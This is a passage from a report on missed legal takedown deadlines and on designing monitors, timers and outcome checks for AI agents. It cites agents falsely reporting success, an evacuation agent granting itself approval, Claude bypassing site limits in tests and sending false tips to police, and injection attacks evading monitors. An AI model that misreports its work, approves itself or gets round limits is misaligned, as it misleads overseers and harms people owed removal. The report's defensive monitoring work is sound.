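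In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, the police said unsolved cases involve grieving families and called on technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

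None of the disclosure deadlines for AI developers appears to have applied. California's law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which are far more serious than a tip caught by a spam filter. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's rules on serious incidents also require much graver harm.

The California law would not have penalised the slow detection in any case, because its 15 days run from discovery. A developer that takes two months to notice an incident and two more weeks to report it is on time, while one that notices the same day and reports after three weeks is late, even though it tells the authorities much sooner. The GDPR partly avoids this problem, because a regulator can fault a company for investigating an alert too slowly.

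The spam filter limited the damage here, but a similar filter could cause a missed deadline elsewhere. When an agent submits a breach notice through a web form, the submission may appear to succeed even though a filter at the other end discards it. The duty register should mark the notice as sent only once it has the authority's receipt number.

### Not knowing, lack of capacity and choice

A company may miss a deadline because nobody knew it was running, nobody had time to do the work, or somebody decided to do other work instead. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better detection does not help a platform that has too few reviewers, and if the platform has decided to ignore a type of report, hiring more reviewers will not change that. Most of the available records do not show which of the three causes led to a missed deadline.

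| Record | Nobody knew | Nobody had time | Somebody chose otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports on X | No evidence | No evidence | Suggested by the faster treatment of copyright reports |
| Interviews with people who reported | Shows requests that never reached the platform | No evidence | No evidence |
| EU moderation database | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Regulators' decisions on late notices | Shows who knew what, and when | Depends on the company's account | Sometimes shown by internal messages |
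| Malpractice survey | Separate category for unknown deadlines | Not separated from procrastination | Not separated from lack of time |
| Tribunal statistics | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Court rulings on excuses | Usually shown | Depends on the lawyer's account | Sometimes shown by testimony |

Lack of capacity is the hardest cause to establish from outside. Proving it requires knowing how many reviewers were on duty, what else was in the queue and how long each case took. Facebook had such records when it built its queue simulator, so large platforms can probably produce them. A regulator that receives only the request and removal dates cannot tell whether a platform was overloaded or indifferent.

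Whether a missed deadline reflects a lack of capacity or a choice also depends on how long the shortage lasts. If three reviewers fall ill on one Saturday, the platform lacks capacity that day, but if it has no reviewer on any Saturday for a year, it has chosen to miss weekend deadlines, even if nobody made that decision about a particular photograph. Twitter's holiday staffing falls somewhere between these cases, because the company could plan for Christmas but could not predict that a breach would happen then.

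## Ways for oversight to catch a deadline before and after it is missed

Many monitors for AI agents examine each tool call before it runs. This suits a ban, such as an election silence, but not a takedown duty, which an agent breaches by never making the call. For example, when researchers reported 25 test images on X as nonconsensual nudity, X took no action on any of them. A monitor that approved or blocked each of X's actions would have found no fault, because it would have had nothing to check.

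### Why blocking actions cannot force a missing one

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks tool calls against rules called contracts. A contract states what the agent must do and what it may assume about its surroundings, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations.

Suppose a company wants its agent to send a confirmation after every refund. In ContrAgent, a language model translates that sentence into a temporal-logic formula, and code links the formula's terms to a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent called the refund tool. The system then translates the formula back into plain language for a person to review. It compiles the approved formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads each tool call. The refund rule needs only two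 states, "nothing owed" and "confirmation owed". A refund moves the machine into "confirmation owed", and a confirmation moves it back.

While the confirmation is outstanding, ContrAgent marks the contract "active", as it does when nothing is owed. The contract fails only if the session ends without the confirmation. ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding duties when the session is ending, giving it a last chance to perform them.

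The end of a session is a poor substitute for a legal deadline. If the New York agent's session closes at 10 p.m. on Friday, the takedown contract fails with almost 48 hours left. If the session stays open until Monday, the contract is still active when the deadline passes on Sunday night. ContrAgent has a test for the time since an event, which Xiao and colleagues leave outside their formal model. The test reads the timestamps recorded with events, so if nothing happens over the weekend, some other program has to add events.

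A stricter kind of contract requires the agent's next action to be a particular tool call and rejects anything else. A platform could use this contract to make the agent enter each new request in the duty register before doing other work, but it would have no effect if the agent had stopped running. The register should list each outstanding duty separately, much as *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes for a monitor's record of unresolved obligations.

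Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Live enforcement of customer-service procedures | Correct handling of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98%; completion of permitted tasks went from 91% to 90% |
| AgentDojo | Replays of runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in tool results | Successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3% |
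| R-Judge | Finding unsafe behaviour in 571 records | F1 score of 91.8, against about 89 for people |
| τ²-bench | Checking recorded customer-service work against written policies | Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but none without breaking a rule in at least one |

The τ²-bench result depends heavily on one minor rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 reliably completed 19% to 59% of tasks with no violation.

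None of these results concerns a deadline in hours, but two show limits of blocking. On SOPBench, using a second language model to judge every call worked as well as ContrAgent on forbidden tasks, but the agent then completed only 24% of the permitted ones. A guard like that could itself cause missed deadlines. On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its work, which would be enough for an attacker to keep a picture online.

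Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check tool calls earlier, while the model is still writing them. Their system, Agent-C, uses a solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again. It can discard part of a call from an open model, but it has to ask a commercial model for a whole new one. In simulated retail and airline customer service, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks.

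Agent-C can also express a duty to act later, such as closing a file after opening it. It checks this duty when the model tries to end the session. If the file is still open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, but the session ends anyway. Agent-C measures time only by position in the list of events, so it treats two calls a second apart the same as two calls a weekend apart.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites Schneider's proof that a monitor that can only stop a program enforces exactly the safety properties, which are rules whose breach can be proved from a finite record. A duty to remove a picture within 48 hours behaves much like a safety property, but stopping the agent at hour 48 would leave the picture online. Monitors that can also insert actions, known as edit automata, can enforce more. Software that supervises takedowns therefore needs its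 own access to the removal tool.

### How monitors lose track of time

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor for an agent that arranges medical evacuations in a simulation. One rule requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within an hour. The monitor applies the rule when the agent asks to launch an aircraft, and refuses the launch if the casualty report is more than an hour old. If the agent never launches an aircraft, it doesn't break the rule. If a platform copied this rule for takedowns due within 48 hours, its monitor would refuse a removal at hour 49, although the platform would still be required to remove the content.

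Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the evacuation framework cannot express a duty such as getting a casualty to surgery. In their 400 simulated missions to deliver a casualty's record, blocking cut the share with a violation from 77% to zero. But the agent abandoned 60 missions because it could reach no permitted facility. Those missions were counted as free of violations, although they would breach a law that required delivery.

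The study also found that a monitor can miscount time without showing any error. A single removal call might simultaneously take a post offline, delete the image file and start a search for copies. If the software passes these facts to the monitor one by one, and the monitor moves its clock forward for each, they appear to happen at three different times. Every time window then stretches by one clock step for each extra fact. Giving all the facts from one call the same timestamp solves this.

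Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that if a monitor measures time by counting events, filtering out irrelevant events can make an old approval look recent. A legal deadline runs on clock time, so the monitor should compare timestamps and never count events.

The length of the period can also depend on the case. In their study of emergency vehicles, Nikou and colleagues used the vehicle's distance and speed to calculate how long a traffic signal had to respond. A vehicle 100 metres away has about seven seconds at 50 km/h and just over three at 110 km/h. The temporal logic they considered allows only fixed limits, such as "within five seconds", so their software calculates the exact deadline when the vehicle makes its request and sends it along as data. The monitor then only has to compare two times.

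A holiday or a clarification can change the end time of a legal deadline, so the monitor also needs to receive that time as data. The register can then replace it without anyone rewriting the monitor's formula.

Researchers can't test timed rules on the usual recordings of agents because these lack real timestamps. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found none in the three collections they examined, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, so they wrote their own logs. In one, a monitor allowed a data export 12 hours after the person had consented and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that existing software can apply such a rule, but not how well it would work on a real agent's logs. They recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, who acted, and the state before and after. For a takedown, the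 before and after states would show whether the picture was online.

### Whether the agent can give the first warning

An agent that noticed it was going to miss a deadline could say so. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability in five models. The researchers recorded each model doing a task without a limit, then showed it the record up to each step and asked it either to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. The budgets were mostly tokens or turns, although a warehouse simulation also included weeks, money and storage space.

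The warnings came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth. Depending on the model, only 37% to 58% of failing runs included an "impossible" rating at any point before the end. False alarms were less common, at 2.2% to 6.6% of the checks on successful runs. A warning from the agent therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the work is on schedule.

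A warning sent when a fifth of the window remains would leave more than nine hours of a 48-hour window, but only 24 minutes of India's two-hour window. Token use is a poor measure of legal time, though, because an agent uses no tokens while a request waits for a reviewer. It can have plenty of its token budget left all weekend as the deadline approaches.

Training improves the yes-or-no judgment. Lin and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy on a puzzle game from 25.5% to about 90%, but trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when moved to a different task. In the warehouse, extrapolating from the spending so far was often as accurate as the models' own cost estimates. A platform should therefore calculate slack with ordinary code and treat any warning from the agent as supplementary.

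### Alarm times for a removal that needs six hours of review

Suppose the woman's request arrives at 9:40 p.m. on Friday and needs six hours of human review. The platform sets aside another hour to remove the picture, check the result and retry if necessary. The review must therefore start by 2:40 p.m. on Sunday.

The server that receives the form creates the register entry and sends the end time to a timer that runs outside the agent's session.

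| Time | Hours since request | What the timer checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9:55 p.m. | 0.25 | Has the agent acknowledged the request? | Start another agent and alert the engineer on call |
| Friday, 11:40 p.m. | 2 | Has a reviewer accepted the case? | Alert the reviewer on duty, then a backup |
| Sunday, 10:40 a.m. | 37 | Is there more than four hours of slack? | Alert the reviewer, the backup and their manager |
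| Sunday, 2:40 p.m. | 41 | Has the review started? | Hide the picture and call in anyone qualified |
| Sunday, 8:40 p.m. | 47 | Has the reviewer decided? | Apply a default that the company chose in advance |
| Sunday, 9:40 p.m. | 48 | Is the picture offline? | Record the breach, alert a lawyer and keep trying to remove it |

An automatic receipt shouldn't count as an acknowledgement, because it shows only that the form works. The agent should have to write the request number and its next step into the register. The reviewer alarm on Friday night is probably the most useful in the table, because if nobody is due to work before Monday, it reveals the problem with 46 hours left. Removal shouldn't wait for the Sunday alarms, which are only a backup, because the Act requires it as soon as possible.

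The two alarms based on slack, at 10:40 a.m. and 2:40 p.m. on Sunday, are set for a review that nobody has started. While a reviewer works at the expected pace, slack stays the same, because the time left and the work left shrink at the same rate. If a reviewer starts at 10:40 a.m. and works for three hours, the slack at 1:40 p.m. is still four hours. If the reviewer then stops, the slack runs out at 5:40 p.m. The timer can therefore detect a stalled review by recalculating slack every few minutes, provided the reviewing software records progress.

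Review times also vary. If one case in ten takes nine hours, a cautious platform should plan for nine and move both slack alarms three hours earlier.

Lawyers need to decide what the system does by default at 8:40 p.m. The timer could call the removal tool itself, which would meet the deadline even if the agent had failed completely. But the platform could lose the Act's good-faith protection if it removes a picture that nobody has judged.

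This timetable is a proposal. The slack times are calculated, but the other times are judgments, and none of the experiments above tested such alarms on a legal duty. The evidence for checking the result independently is much better.

### Checking the picture instead of the agent's report

Agents often report success when they have failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

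*RUIBench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that control robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed 82% of the tasks it failed, and Codex 71%. Telling an agent which of its actions had failed only reduced such claims from 87.5% of failures to 81.2%. These figures come from 30 tasks, and neither programming nor robotics is much like content removal, so the rate for takedowns could be quite different.

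A second program can catch many of these false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the agent's log, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. A takedown platform can check more easily by trying to load the picture.

One successful check may not be enough. In an experiment described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent tested the database in the brief moment when it worked and reported success. Separate checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. A removed picture can also come back, for example from a stored copy, so the platform should check right after the removal, at the deadline and the next day.

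The check should cover the post, the image file's own address and every known copy. It should run from outside the company's network and without a staff login, because staff may see a different version of the page. The register should store these addresses before the agent starts work because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns, an agent can choose evidence that makes a wrong action look successful.

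If the checking program fails to connect, it should record "not checked" and try again, because a failed connection doesn't prove that the picture is offline. In the vehicle study, Nikou and colleagues similarly recorded the time as missing if they didn't know when the security evidence was produced, because filling in the current time would have made old evidence look new.

In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues found that their agent could grant itself permission to release a record and then release it. They fixed this by recording who produced each approval and ignoring any that came from the agent. A duty register can apply the same rule by accepting the status "discharged" only from the checking program.

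### Failures that the alarms would miss

The timer can't track a request that never enters the register. The woman might write to a general support address, or a spam filter might delete her message. The platform can compare the number of messages received through each channel with the number of register entries and recorded rejections. If 214 forms arrive on Friday and the register accounts for only 213, someone has to find the missing one. The count of messages received must come from a system that the agent can't edit.

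The evacuation study shows how easily a route can escape notice. It found three tools that could place a protected record somewhere without going through the location check, and each discovery was accidental. The study then added a test that tries every such tool. A platform could send a test message through every route a request might take, including old forms and its app.

A wrong trigger time is harder to notice because every alarm still goes off, but at the wrong time. If the register wrongly counted from the woman's Saturday link instead of her Friday message, the four-hour warning would come at 9:15 p.m. on Sunday, 25 minutes before the real deadline. The timer can't detect this error, so a person or a second program has to recalculate a sample of trigger times from the original messages.

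Too many alarms can be as bad as too few, because staff stop reading them. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs for the study of existing benchmarks, their general rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a platform with 500 harmless requests a day would get about 147 false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues concluded that the rules were suitable for choosing cases for human review but not for blocking actions.

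Even a fairly accurate alarm can send mostly false alerts if real problems are rare. Suppose 10 of 500 requests are in danger of missing their deadline. An alarm that catches nine of them and also fires on 5% of the others will send about 34 alerts, and only about one in four will be real. The platform can reduce the number of alerts by sending one for a shared cause, such as a broken removal tool, instead of one for every affected request.

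The platform can also set the alarm threshold according to the consequences of acting or waiting. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) weighs the cost of acting on an alarm, the harm that acting could prevent and the cost of compensating for unnecessary action. On logs from real organisations, choosing the threshold this way worked better than using a fixed one. For an intimate image, delay causes great harm and an extra phone call takes little effort, so the platform should accept more false alarms than it would for routine paperwork.

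A later version of this work, *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), allows only one alarm per case because it assumes that the first one leads to action. This assumption fails if the reviewer is asleep. The timer should keep an alarm open until a person accepts it, and call someone else if nobody answers within 15 minutes.

A better solution is to count only the hours when somebody is working as slack. Suppose a request arrives at 10 a.m. on Saturday, and the only reviewer works from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. every day. The review has to finish by 9 p.m. on Sunday to leave an hour for the removal, so it must start by 3 p.m. that day. A timer that ignored the reviewer's hours would put the last safe start at 3 a.m. on Monday and give its four-hour warning at 11 p.m. on Sunday, eight hours after the review had to start.

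The monitoring software can also fail. Ferrando describes two settings for a monitor that doesn't answer in time. "Fail-open" lets the action go ahead, and "fail-closed" blocks it. Blocking is safer for a post during an election silence, but blocking a removal at 9:30 p.m. on Sunday would cause the breach that the monitor was supposed to prevent. The platform therefore has to choose a setting for each kind of duty. The timer should also send a signal every minute to another system, which alerts an engineer if the signals stop.

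Apart from the measured results, these remedies are inferences. A platform would have to find out whether they work on its own queue.

### Measuring the system with planted requests

The platform can do that by sending itself test requests. Testers could post AI-made images of invented adults on accounts that only they and the moderation system can see, then request removal through the normal form. Because the images show nobody real, the requests probably create no legal duty, and a failure would harm no one. The agent and the reviewers should not be able to tell which requests are tests, but the company should inform reviewers that it runs them.

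Most of the test requests should be ordinary, to show how often the system raises an alarm for no reason. In the rest, testers would introduce a fault that a particular alarm ought to catch:

| Planted fault | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| Someone closes the agent's session right after the request arrives | The acknowledgement alarm after 15 minutes |
| The reviewer on duty doesn't respond | The reviewer alarm after two hours, followed by a call to the backup |
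| The review stops halfway | A slack alarm |
| The removal tool reports success but leaves the picture online | The outside check |
| The request goes to the support address | The comparison of messages with register entries |
| The register contains a trigger time that is ten hours late | The recalculation from the original message |

One of the three most important measurements is the rate of missed duties, which is the share of test pictures still online at the deadline. Testers should measure this themselves and ignore what the agent reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) follows the same principle when it tests agents' progress reports, taking the true state of a task only from the environment's records.

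Useful warning time is the time left before the deadline when a person accepts the alarm, minus the time needed to finish the work. If a reviewer accepts the 10:40 a.m. alarm at noon on Sunday, 9 hours and 40 minutes remain. With seven hours of work to do, the useful warning time is 2 hours and 40 minutes. If nobody accepts the alarm until 4 p.m., it is minus 1 hour and 20 minutes, which is too late to finish on time. Kekatos and colleagues measured warnings in tool calls when they replayed successful AgentDojo attacks. Their rules fired before the final harmful call in 52% of cases, usually one call earlier. A platform needs to measure warnings in hours, because one call could take a second or a weekend.

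The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary test requests that set off an alarm even though the work was on schedule. Testers should report it alongside the number of missed duties, because a platform can easily improve either figure by making the other worse.

The tests take up reviewers' time, which could delay real requests. To check only the early alarms, testers can withdraw each request as soon as a reviewer accepts it. They will still need many full tests, because a platform that misses none of 50 planted deadlines could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. Testers should also spread the requests over many nights and weekends, because requests sent during a single outage would all fail for the same reason.
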